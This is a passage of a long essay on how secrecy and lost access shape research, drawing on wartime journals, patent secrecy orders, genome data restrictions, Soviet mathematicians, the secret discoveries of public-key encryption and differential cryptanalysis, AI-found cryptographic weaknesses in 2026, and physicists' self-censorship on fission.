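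Two findings leave room for doubt. Scientists who had relied on foreign work from their own camp also seem to have lost output, about half as much, and the difference between the two losses is not statistically significant. If the losses were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. The cut-off fields also had not recovered by 1930, although by 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as fast as before the war. Scientists who miss ten years of a subject may not be able to catch up easily, but a lasting change unrelated to access would produce the same pattern. And because the war interrupted journals, conferences and friendships together, we can't tell from the study how much of the loss better library deliveries would have prevented.

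### Patents that the US government kept secret

Scientists in 1914 lost access to others' results because their countries were at war, not because anyone had chosen which results to withhold. During the Second World War, the United States did choose. From July 1940 the Patent Office could order an inventor to keep an application secret if publishing it might harm national defence. The inventor could not appeal the order or get a patent while it lasted, and from 1941 could go to prison for two years for telling anyone about the invention.

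In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) reports that the office issued more than 11,000 of these orders, covering about one application in 25. The share was far higher in sensitive fields, at 45% in cryptography and 38% in radar from 1939 to 1945. At the end of November 1945, the government cancelled nearly all the orders at once, keeping fewer than 800, mostly on nuclear energy. Gross identified 8,475 of the orders in government records. About three-quarters of the applications under those orders later became patents, and he studied these, excluding patents from the atomic bomb project.

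Firms moved away from the fields in which they had received secrecy orders. Gross compared firms' patenting before and after the war according to how many of their wartime applications the government had made secret. The estimates imply that the chance of patenting in a field in the late 1940s fell by 27 percentage points more for a firm that had received orders on all its applications in that field than for one that had received them on almost none. Most of that gap remained in the late 1950s. Small firms reacted most strongly, while firms that had done wartime research for the government's Office of Scientific Research and Development showed no clear change.

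Some of these firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks they did less research, on the grounds that small firms reacted more than large ones, even though large firms would have found it easier to rely on trade secrets. This argument is reasonable but indirect.

Secrecy also held up the work of other inventors. To measure this, Gross compared inventions that were secret for different lengths of time. Comparing secret patents with public ones would have hidden the effect, because the government chose the most important inventions to keep secret, and these eventually received about one and a half times as many citations as others of the same age and type. An application from 1940 might stay secret for five years, but one from June 1945 came out within months. Among firms without wartime research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely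 to receive a later citation than those from 1940, after allowing for the same difference among patents that were never secret. The gap was largest for citations from inventions that came three or four years after the original, and then it faded. A few years' worth of inventions that would have built on the secret work were missing, although inventors did use that work later.

This effect does not appear across all patents combined, because the government's research contractors show no sign of it, possibly because they could ask for permission to share a secret invention with trusted suppliers. If so, that is encouraging for anyone who wants to share sensitive research within a limited group. But contractors also had the government as a customer, which gave them a reason to develop inventions they could not sell to anyone else.

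### Did the secrecy orders work?

The evidence that the orders achieved their purpose is about as good as the evidence of the harm they did. Gross collected 1,143 words that first appeared in patent application titles during the war, nearly 100 of them from secret applications. He then counted how often each word appeared each year in the full text of patents that had never been secret and in the millions of books Google has scanned. If the secrets had leaked into print, words from secret applications should have started to spread during the war.

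Until 1945, the use of words from secret applications grew no more than the use of words from open ones. When the secrecy orders ended that year, use of the words from secret applications jumped in both patents and books, and it stayed higher for at least ten years. Words from applications that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such jump in books. The secret inventions clearly interested a lot of people, and the public had seen very little of them for up to five years.

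The product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont show a similar pattern. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, while about 10% of comparable terms from open patents did. The difference had disappeared by 1949. This was both a success and a drawback of the secrecy orders, which hid the chemicals by keeping them off the market.

These tests can detect only leaks into print. A spy's report to Berlin would not appear in Google Books, and German engineers may have invented some of the same things independently. The military also classified much of its own research, so the patent orders were not the only reason the secrets stayed out of print. Gross therefore has strong evidence that the secrets stayed out of public view, but almost none about whether the enemy had the same technology anyway.

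The total damage to American invention is just as uncertain. It may have been small, since the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war. Gross had no clean comparison for the whole economy, and he didn't try to put a value on the military advantage, which was the reason for the orders.

### Smaller barriers in genetics

Even a mild restriction can slow research down. The private company Celera raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to read the human genome, and released a draft in 2001. Anyone could look at Celera's data, and academics could use them freely for non-commercial research. But companies had to pay for access, in some cases $5 million to $15 million a year, and needed a licence to sell anything based on the data. The restriction on each gene ended when the public project read the same gene, and by 2003 it had read them all.

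Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared about 1,700 Celera genes with other genes that scientists first sequenced in the same year. By 2009, the average Celera gene had been the subject of 1.2 scientific papers, compared with 2.1 for the others. About 3% of Celera genes had led to a diagnostic test available to patients, compared with 5.4% of the others.

The restrictions explain only part of this gap. The public project had first targeted genes with known medical importance, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were less promising on average. Williams accounted for this by following the same genes before and after they became free, and by comparing Celera genes that became free in 2002 with those that became free in 2003. Earlier interest in a gene did not predict in which of the two years it became free. Across all her tests,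 she estimates that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30%.

Scientists were soon publishing about as many papers a year on the genes whose restrictions ended in 2003 as on those whose restrictions ended in 2002. But they had linked fewer of the 2003 genes to a disease or other trait, and that gap remained years later. One simple explanation that fits the data is that the extra year of restriction put knowledge of the later genes a year behind, and it did not catch up.

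The world may still have been better off with Celera. After the company announced its plans, the public project moved its finishing date up from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credited the competition. If the hope of selling data brought the whole genome forward by two years, the gain could easily outweigh a temporary loss on 6% of the genes.

Research on engineered mice offers a test of the reverse case, in which access became easier. DuPont held patents on methods for altering the genes of laboratory mice. In 1998 and 1999, according to the American Economic Association, the US National Institutes of Health signed agreements with DuPont that made these methods much cheaper for researchers to use. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared later research using the mice covered by the agreements with research using other engineered mice, and found that work on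 the newly opened mice increased significantly. Williams reports that an earlier version of the study found that citations rose by 20 to 40%, close to her own figure for genes.

Most of the increase came from scientists who used the mice for new lines of research, and many of them were new to the work. *Of Mice and Academics* reports no fall in the creation of new engineered mice, which counts against one argument for strong patents, that people will stop inventing things if they have to share them cheaply. The academics who made the mice may have had other motives, such as reputation, so a company that earns its money from its inventions might react differently.

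Isolation made the two wartime camps less alike, while openness led to more varied research on mice. Both findings can be true because separate groups can drift apart while fewer kinds of people build on each result.

### When Soviet mathematicians arrived in America

Opening a silo can hurt people as well as help them, as the end of the Soviet Union shows. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely apart from the West since the 1920s. In 1936 the authorities attacked the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin for, among other things, saving his best results for foreign journals, and from then on his colleagues published almost entirely in Russian. Officials opened their letters and required them to get special permission to publish abroad.

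Soviet and American mathematicians came to specialise in different subjects. Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* reports 1.4 Soviet papers on integral equations for every American one in the 1980s, although Americans published about three times as much mathematics overall. In statistics the ratio was only 0.06. Much of this specialisation came from the influence of a few people. Andrey Kolmogorov's students in Moscow built up some subjects that hardly existed in the United States, and American mathematicians built up others.

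After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated. About 30% of them settled in the United States, according to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER, 2012). This gave Borjas and Doran their natural experiment, because some American mathematicians suddenly had many new colleagues in their own area of mathematics and others had almost none. Hardly anyone had expected the collapse, so few Americans could have chosen their area with it in mind.

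Many Americans were delighted at first, and Persi Diaconis, a mathematician then at Harvard, told the New York Times in 1990 that the Soviet visits had been "fantastic". But the Americans whose subjects overlapped most with the newcomers' then published less. They also became less likely to write a paper of the highest impact, and more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing. The newcomers' own papers roughly made up for the loss, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the country's total output of mathematics grew much.

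This doesn't show that Soviet ideas were useless to Americans, because new competitors arrived along with the ideas. Universities did not create hundreds of extra posts for the newcomers. When posts and journal pages are limited, a newcomer's better paper displaces someone else's weaker one, so the number of papers stays the same even if mathematics improves. Borjas and Doran also looked at countries that received few émigrés, where Soviet papers competed for journal space but Soviet mathematicians did not compete for jobs. They concluded that competition for journal space and competition for jobs both mattered. Sharing results without moving people should therefore hurt fewer researchers, though probably still some.

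### Why safety is a different outcome

These five studies count papers, patents, citations and new words. Williams comes closest to measuring a practical benefit, with her diagnostic tests, but none of the studies measures avoided harm. Counting output is a tolerable proxy for benefit in most science, because more research is usually better. In AI safety, the value of more research depends on what it is for. A 25% fall in follow-on work would be a loss if the original result was a way to detect deception by an AI model, but it would be the purpose of secrecy if the result was a way to remove a model's safeguards. For a dual-use result like RLHF, people may not know at the time whether less follow-on work is good or bad.

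Average output is also a poor guide when one failure can do most of the damage. A field could publish a third fewer papers and still find every serious fault, or publish as many as before and miss a critical one. Paper counts can even make isolation look productive, because if two companies each spend a year discovering the same weakness in their models and both publish it, the count rises by two instead of one.

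Losing access to others' results would probably hurt AI safety research too, because safety researchers build on each other's work much as biochemists do. The finding on the top 1% of papers may be the most relevant, since outsiders cite the leading AI companies' published safety work more than that of any university in Strauss and colleagues' comparison. If those companies published less of it, outside researchers would lose some of the work they use most. The size of the loss is much harder to predict, because a biochemist who waited 500 days for a journal in 1917 still had a laboratory to work in, while outside safety researchers may not have access to the model they want to study.

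## What happens when one part of a field works in secret?

A group that works in secret can stay ahead of the rest of its field for years, but perhaps not permanently. In cryptography, British government mathematicians made one major discovery about three and a half years before academics did, and a team at IBM made another about sixteen years before. Academics eventually made both discoveries independently, although secrets that lasted longer may have left no record.

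Secrecy is normal in cryptography. Ellis explains in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that most scientists want to publish first, but a cryptographer's work is most valuable when adversaries know least about it. Government cryptographers therefore work in closed communities, which must be large enough for members to check each other's results. From the 1970s, academics and companies worked openly on many of the same problems.

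### Two discoveries of public-key encryption

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. Armed forces had to distribute enormous numbers of these keys. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, recalled that everyone considered this unavoidable, so nobody looked for an alternative.

Ellis changed his mind after he came across a Bell Telephone report from 1944. Its unknown author proposed that the person receiving a phone call should add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver knew what noise he had added and could subtract it. The system was impractical, but it needed no shared secret, because the receiver took part in the encryption.

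One night in bed, Ellis wondered whether the same could work for ordinary encrypted messages, and within minutes he had a proof that it could. He imagined three lookup tables that anyone could own. The receiver picks a secret random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the result to the sender. The sender uses that result and the message to look up a ciphertext in the second table. The receiver then uses the ciphertext and the secret number to look up the message in the third table. If the tables are large and random enough, an eavesdropper cannot work backwards to the secret number. Nobody could build such tables, but Ellis's classified report of January 1970 showed that this kind of encryption was possible.

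Clifford Cocks, a GCHQ mathematician, found a practical method in November 1973. It relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is very hard. Suppose the receiver chooses the primes 5 and 7, keeps them secret and announces their product, $n = 35$. To send the message 2, the sender raises it to the power 35, divides by 35 and keeps the remainder:

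$$2^{35} \bmod 35 = 18$$

The receiver now needs a power that undoes the first one. This is a number $d$ for which $35d$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $(5-1)(7-1) = 24$. The number 11 works, because $35 \times 11 = 385 = 16 \times 24 + 1$. So the receiver calculates

$$18^{11} \bmod 35 = 2$$

and has the message. An eavesdropper sees 35 and 18, but needs the two primes to get to 24 and then to 11. Anyone can split 35 into its factors, but in the 1970s nobody could do that for the product of two primes with a hundred digits each. Cocks's own version did the last step separately for each prime, which takes less computation and gives the same answer.

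Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, soon found a different scheme and later simplified it into a way for two people to agree on a key in public. Suppose everyone knows the numbers 2 and 11. One person secretly picks 3 and sends $2^3 = 8$. The other secretly picks 4 and sends $2^4 \bmod 11 = 5$. Each then raises the number they received to their secret power, and both get 4, since $5^3 \bmod 11 = 8^4 \bmod 11 = 4$. They can use this number as a key, although neither ever sent it.

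Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working in the open in the United States, published the general idea in June 1976 but had no working method. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the history centre of the US National Security Agency (NSA), reports that Ellis read their paper and concluded in a classified note that July that they had little idea how to make it work. About a month later, Diffie and Hellman had found Williamson's method. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described the method now called RSA. It is a slightly more general form of Cocks's scheme, because the receiver can choose the sender's power freely. With $n = 35$ the receiver could choose 5, which would give the sender much less multiplying to do.

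| Result | GCHQ's internal report | Open publication |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 |
| A method based on multiplying primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 |
| Agreeing on a key in public | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 |

Williamson wrote up the last result long after he thought of it, so GCHQ's real lead there was longer than the dates suggest.

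An NSA official recognised in October 1976 that the idea was no longer secret, and titled his memo "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret". But GCHQ hid its part in the discovery for another 21 years. When Diffie met Ellis in 1982 and asked him how he had invented it, Ellis answered that Diffie was the one who had. GCHQ published the story in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

### What the secret group left for others to find

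Diffie and Hellman's second paper of 1976 also introduced digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message. The writer applies the private key to the message, and anyone can undo this with the public key. If the result makes sense, only the holder of the private key could have produced the message. Cocks's scheme could also have been used for signatures, with no new mathematics.

Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, thinks that GCHQ missed digital signatures because it worked for the military. An army hands out keys down the chain of command, and soldiers seldom need to communicate securely with strangers, while businesses and private citizens constantly do. He concludes that GCHQ had the mathematics but never understood its significance, and notes that the first military device to use public keys appeared only in the 1980s.

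According to Ellis, the work began with the problem of managing keys, so Schneier goes too far when he writes that GCHQ did not see the method as a solution to it. The evidence on signatures is also weaker than it seems, because Ellis said at the start of his account that he would not mention specific applications. GCHQ may have considered signatures and seen no use for them. Schneier's explanation would still hold in that case, because the people who needed signatures did not know there was anything to ask for.

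The open researchers also tried approaches that the closed community had not thought of. Ellis admits that nobody inside anticipated the encryption schemes that Ralph Merkle and Hellman based on the knapsack problem (finding which items from a list add up to a given total). Those schemes turned out to be weak, so GCHQ lost little by missing them.

Secrecy seems to have gained Britain very little here. GCHQ could have used public keys for a few years while others could not, but there is no public sign that it did. Everyone else probably lost little too, because getting the idea three years earlier, in 1973, would still have been long before most people had computers to connect. The NSA mathematician Robert Kibler feared in 1979 that the spread of such ideas would erode the agencies' technical advantage. Bomgardner thinks the NSA coped well, but he writes for the NSA, and outsiders cannot check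 which messages it failed to read.

### An attack that IBM kept quiet

The IBM team discovered a way to break ciphers, which gave the government a much better reason to keep the discovery secret. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. IBM's cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 after the NSA had given IBM technical advice. The government published the complete cipher but not the reasons for its design.

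Coppersmith (1994), who had been on the team, finally gave those reasons in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. By 1974 the team knew of the attack now called differential cryptanalysis, which they called the "T attack". The design rules would have revealed the attack to anyone who studied them. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the rules secret because the attack worked against many ciphers, and publishing it would have reduced the American lead over other countries in code-breaking.

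DES scrambles a message in 64-bit blocks, using sixteen rounds and a 56-bit key. Each round combines half of the block with bits of the key using XOR, written $\oplus$, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The result goes through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. An attacker who tries to follow one message through this process gets stuck immediately, because every round mixes in unknown key bits.

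Differential cryptanalysis avoids the problem by following the difference between two messages. If $a$ and $b$ are pieces of the two messages and $k$ is the same piece of key, then

$$(a \oplus k) \oplus (b \oplus k) = a \oplus b$$

and the key has disappeared. Take $a = 0110$, $b = 0011$ and $k = 1101$. Combining each with the key gives 1011 and 1110, which differ in the second and fourth bits, just as $a$ and $b$ do. The attacker knows that difference without knowing the key.

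The S-boxes make the next step uncertain, but less uncertain than it should be. For any given input difference, the 64 possible inputs to an S-box form 32 pairs. If a box spread their output differences evenly, each of the sixteen possible differences would turn up twice. But in the first S-box of DES, when the input difference is 110100, one output difference turns up eight times, so the attacker can predict it with a one-in-four chance of being right. By stringing such predictions together, the attacker can guess how a difference will change through almost the whole cipher. Most pairs of messages won't follow the predicted path, but a pair that ends with the predicted difference probably did, and the attacker can use it to work out bits of the key.

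IBM's defence was to make every such path extremely unlikely. The designers chose the S-boxes so that no output difference ever turns up for more than eight of the 32 pairs, which means that each S-box on the path reduces the attacker's chance to a quarter or less. They also made small differences spread. Two inputs that differ in one bit must give outputs that differ in at least two, and the wiring between rounds sends the four output bits of each box to six different boxes. The aim was for an average of at least 1.6 boxes in every round to receive a difference. Over the twelve rounds that an attacker has to predict, that makes about 19 boxes, and the chance of getting them all right is at most

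$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{19} \approx \frac{1}{270\text{ billion}}$$

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, started working on the attack in Israel in 1988 and published it from 1990 onwards. Their best version against full DES requires the attacker to choose about $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) messages and have them all encrypted on the victim's machine. Coppersmith considers this infeasible, and for a cash machine it surely is.

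### The ciphers that outsiders designed

Cipher designers who didn't know about the attack did much worse. The Japanese company NTT created a cipher called FEAL, similar in structure to DES but faster on cheap processors. In 1988 Bert den Boer broke its first version, which had four rounds, with at most 10,000 chosen messages. NTT doubled the number of rounds. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) reports that an attack partly derived from Biham and Shamir's own then broke the new version with 10,000 chosen messages. It also notes that descriptions of FEAL had presented both versions as better than DES in several respects.

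Comparing 10,000 messages with 140 trillion exaggerates how much IBM's secret knowledge helped, because the second version of FEAL had only half as many rounds as DES. When Biham and Shamir cut DES to eight rounds, they could break it in two minutes on a personal computer. But they also extended their attack to versions of FEAL with up to 31 rounds, so FEAL had other weaknesses too. A designer who knew about the attack would also have been very unlikely to choose only eight rounds.

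Biham and Shamir's work on DES is better evidence. They altered its parts one at a time, for instance by changing the order of the S-boxes or the wiring between rounds, and found that almost any change made it much weaker. IBM and the NSA had given the public a strong cipher without explaining what made it strong. Anyone could use it safely as it was, but someone who tried to improve it could easily ruin it. One of the ciphers Biham and Shamir attacked was a published variant meant to make DES faster without any loss of security.

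The secrecy worked for about sixteen years and let IBM share the protection while hiding the attack. During that time, the United States presumably kept a useful way to break foreign ciphers. Its value is unknown because the NSA has not said which ciphers it broke this way, and other governments may have found the attack too. Gross's study of wartime patents had the same limitation.

The secrecy mostly harmed people outside the arrangement. Companies built and sold ciphers with a flaw that a few Americans could have pointed out, and their customers relied on them. Academics spent at least two years finding something that IBM already knew. The secrecy also damaged trust in DES, because many people suspected that the hidden design rules concealed a trap door, a deliberate weakness that would let the NSA read messages. Coppersmith wrote his paper partly to end that suspicion. He had helped design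 the cipher and said openly that he had strong opinions about it, but Biham and Shamir's independent results support him on this point.

DES still had a weakness despite the secret expertise behind it. Outsiders complained from the beginning that its 56-bit key was too short. Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day by trying every possibility, which needed no secret mathematics. The government kept the key at 56 bits. Even after Biham and Shamir had published differential cryptanalysis, Coppersmith would not tell them whether it was the strongest attack his team knew.

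### The findings of 2026

AI companies faced the same choices in the autumn of 2026, when their models began to find weaknesses in cryptography. They published one set of results and withheld another.

The published results concern post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. Much of it relies on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions where certain points are very hard to find. On 30 November Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for problems on lattices with extra algebraic structure, which it found with AI. Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use such lattices.

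With this algorithm, the difficulty grows more slowly as the lattice gets bigger. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who gives the number of steps as $n^{O(\log n)}$, where $n$ measures the size of the lattice's structure. Ignoring constants, which can be huge, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is $2^{64}$ at $n = 256$, while the exponential $2^n$ is $2^{256}$. Doubling $n$ raises the first only to $2^{81}$, but the second to $2^{512}$. Making the lattice bigger therefore adds much less security than cryptographers had expected. However, the number of steps also grows exponentially with the lattice's rank, a separate quantity, and the attack's practical importance may depend on whether someone can improve that part.

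Anthropic had shown the work privately to several outside cryptographers two weeks before. Their assessment, the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), finds that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the current standards than older attacks, which are already far from feasible. The group expects the attack to improve but still advises people to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems far more easily.

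Even two weeks of confidentiality were difficult to maintain. Before publication, cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the paper's title, a string of characters that would let him prove later that he had known it. A hash should not reveal the text behind it, but Michael DeBono used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash. The title revealed no method, but it added to ten days of rumours that encryption was about to collapse. In *How to Respond Not if but When*, Knodel (2026) uses those rumours as an example of why people should sometimes wait before they communicate.

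The withheld results are more serious, since they affect systems in use today. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and are unrelated to the lattice results. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. It is sensible to withhold these results, which somebody might be able to use, while publishing an attack that nobody can carry out.

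### Should the research itself stop?

The NSA apparently wanted to slow the research as well as keep its results secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government since the summer that they were making much faster progress than expected. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause, partly because officials feared that China might steal the work.

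Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, reports that all three companies agreed to pause, Anthropic in October and Google in November. VandeHei was not sure that all three had agreed, and the joint statement does not mention a pause. The sources also told Reuters that the NSA was considering one rule that would give it the first look at any significant finding and another that would require security clearances for sensitive work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the government is right to make such decisions about code-breaking.

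The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts the secrecy but opposes the pause. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully and give people time to repair their systems, but that slowing the research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things. Nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She also thinks cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument with approval in their statement.

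The older cases only partly support her on containment. Outsiders did catch up both times, but sixteen years is a long time, and a secret about today's weaknesses only has to last until people have replaced the vulnerable systems. That may take months for the two companies. Banks, governments and makers of hard-to-update equipment will probably need years, and the secret is unlikely to last as long as IBM's did. Two rival companies made their discoveries within months of each other, if "recent months" in their statement is accurate, and some estimates in the Reuters story put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

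The warning to the public may shorten that time further. Nobody had looked for Ellis's proof for years, but he found it in minutes once an old report convinced him it was possible. On 2 December the US government in effect told every cryptographer that there were new weaknesses to find. It had little choice, because people will not replace a system they believe is sound. IBM did not face this dilemma with DES because it built the defence in before anyone used the cipher.

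A pause also stops the work that would reveal how bad the weaknesses are and whether the replacements share them. IBM could harden DES only because its team had studied the attack first. According to one of the Reuters sources, Anthropic has already lost nearly two months to the pause, while defenders badly want to know which systems to replace first. The case for a pause is strongest if the companies cannot protect their files, because then an adversary might get every new result before defenders can use it.

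Requiring security clearances could do more lasting damage. One source told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work, and the companies would have to seek exemptions for foreign staff or exclude them. The remaining group would be smaller and more focused on the government's needs, much like the group at GCHQ that had the means to make digital signatures but left outsiders to develop them.

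## Can scientists keep a dangerous finding from rivals, and what does secrecy do to safety?

American physicists kept several important findings about nuclear fission from Germany during the Second World War, at first without any government order. This probably didn't change the course of the war, and at least one Soviet physicist inferred from the sudden silence in their journals that they were working on a bomb. Secrecy inside the American project also seems to have endangered its own workers, because those who didn't know what they were handling couldn't handle it safely.

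### Szilard's campaign of 1939

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin discovered that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split, or fission, releases new neutrons, those can split further nuclei. Whether a chain reaction follows depends on

$$k = \nu p$$

where $\nu$ is the average number of neutrons each fission releases and $p$ is the chance that any one of them causes another fission. The reaction grows if $k$ is above 1. If $\nu$ is 2, more than half of the neutrons must cause another fission, but if it is 3.5, fewer than a third need to. In early 1939 nobody knew $\nu$, and few laboratories could measure it.

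Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret (Weart, 1976, *Scientists with a secret*). In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. British physicists thought this was unworkable and suspected he wanted money.

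After the discovery of fission, Szilard approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival team in Paris, that it might become necessary to stop publishing. He promised to cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy. The French heard no more for weeks, so in March they published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

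The Columbia group found the same thing independently and sent its papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then persuaded Fermi to have the journal delay publishing them. The French paper appeared around this time, so Fermi thought there was no secret left. Szilard replied that $\nu$ was still unpublished, and that silence would put pressure on Joliot-Curie, because the Americans would see his results but he would not see theirs.

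Szilard's friends cabled Paris on 31 March with a detailed plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to record who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Several leading British physicists agreed to support the plan, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that anyone could keep such a secret from military experts.

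The French refused. In the official American account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, Smyth wrote that the apparent reason was one letter in the *Physical Review*, submitted before all the Americans had joined the pact. Weart found more reasons. The French cable cited an American news release about neutrons from uranium, but these neutrons were a harmless by-product of fission and could not sustain a chain reaction. Joliot-Curie also believed in open science, needed discoveries to attract money for nuclear power, and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact proposed, as far as he knew, by two refugees. He thought laboratories everywhere were working on the problem, but only Columbia was doing a similar experiment.

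On 22 April the French published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. It prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began official research. Szilard's plan might have delayed that research, though German physicists already knew about fission and could have measured the number of neutrons themselves.

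### How American physicists censored themselves

Once the war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. The US government's uranium committee did almost nothing about secrecy. When Szilard raised the issue in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

Szilard had already withheld his own paper on how a reactor might work. He also proposed paying young, little-known physicists compensation for not publishing. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later called plutonium. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it, and Szilard persuaded him to hold the paper back.

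Three weeks later, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley published the first step of that route. Voluntary restraint depended on each author recognising that a result was dangerous, but McMillan and Abelson were studying elements heavier than uranium and had not seen the connection with fission.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin organised a better system through the National Research Council. Smyth reports that Breit first proposed a censorship committee there in April. Editors sent Breit papers on fission, and his committee reviewed them by mail, approving the harmless ones and circulating the rest to a limited number of researchers. Breit promised that withheld papers would eventually be published with their original date and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley wrote that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but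 France was now falling.

Breit's committee worked partly because nearly all important American physics papers went through the *Physical Review*. AI researchers with their own non-publication policies have no such central point of control. Glenn Seaborg's group discovered plutonium at Berkeley at the end of 1940 and submitted two letters to the journal. According to Bernstein's *Secrets*, the journal did not publish the details until after the war. But Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a physicist in the German project, had suggested a similar route to a bomb in July 1940, so the general idea was not an American secret.

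### Did the graphite secret stop a German reactor?

Neutrons released by fission move too fast to split more uranium efficiently. A reactor therefore needs a moderator, a material that slows them down without absorbing many. Heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind, works very well but was extremely scarce. Industry made graphite, a form of carbon, by the ton, but nobody knew how many neutrons carbon absorbed.

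In the spring of 1940, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons carbon absorbed and found that it absorbed very few. Szilard asked them not to publish. Fermi lost his temper, but the Columbia physicist George Pegram, who oversaw the group, eventually asked him to keep the figure secret. Weart thinks that publication "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war, because German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Soviet and British physicists also neglected carbon, so the secrecy also kept useful information from a future ally and a friendly country.

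The German conclusion came from an experiment by Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in January 1941. They put a neutron source inside a sphere of graphite bricks and measured how far the neutrons spread. The absorption per atom, $\sigma_a$, follows from

$$\sigma_a = \frac{1}{3N^2\sigma_s L^2}$$

where $N$ is the density of atoms, $\sigma_s$ measures how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, and $L$ is the typical distance, here about 36 cm. The result was 9.2 millibarns, a unit for how large a target an atom presents to a neutron. Bothe then burned some graphite, measured the absorption of the ash at 1.7 millibarns and subtracted it, which left 7.5 for pure carbon. Another German physicist had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8. Allowing for error, Bothe judged that carbon was hardly usable even when manufacturers made it by the best known methods.

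After the war Werner Heisenberg, the project's best-known physicist, blamed Bothe for leaving air between the bricks. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject this explanation. They simulated the experiment and found that even 1% air would have raised the absorption to 17.7 millibarns. One real error was Bothe's value for $\sigma_s$, which was almost a fifth too low. Fermi used nearly the same value. Correcting it reduces Bothe's figure for the graphite to about 7.7.

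Most of that absorption came from impurities. In these conditions a boron atom absorbs roughly 200,000 times as many neutrons as a carbon atom, and Bothe's graphite contained about seven boron atoms per million, with a trace of cadmium. In millibarns, that gives

$$\underbrace{3.15}_{\text{carbon}} + \underbrace{4.3}_{\text{boron}} + \underbrace{0.25}_{\text{cadmium}} \approx 7.7$$

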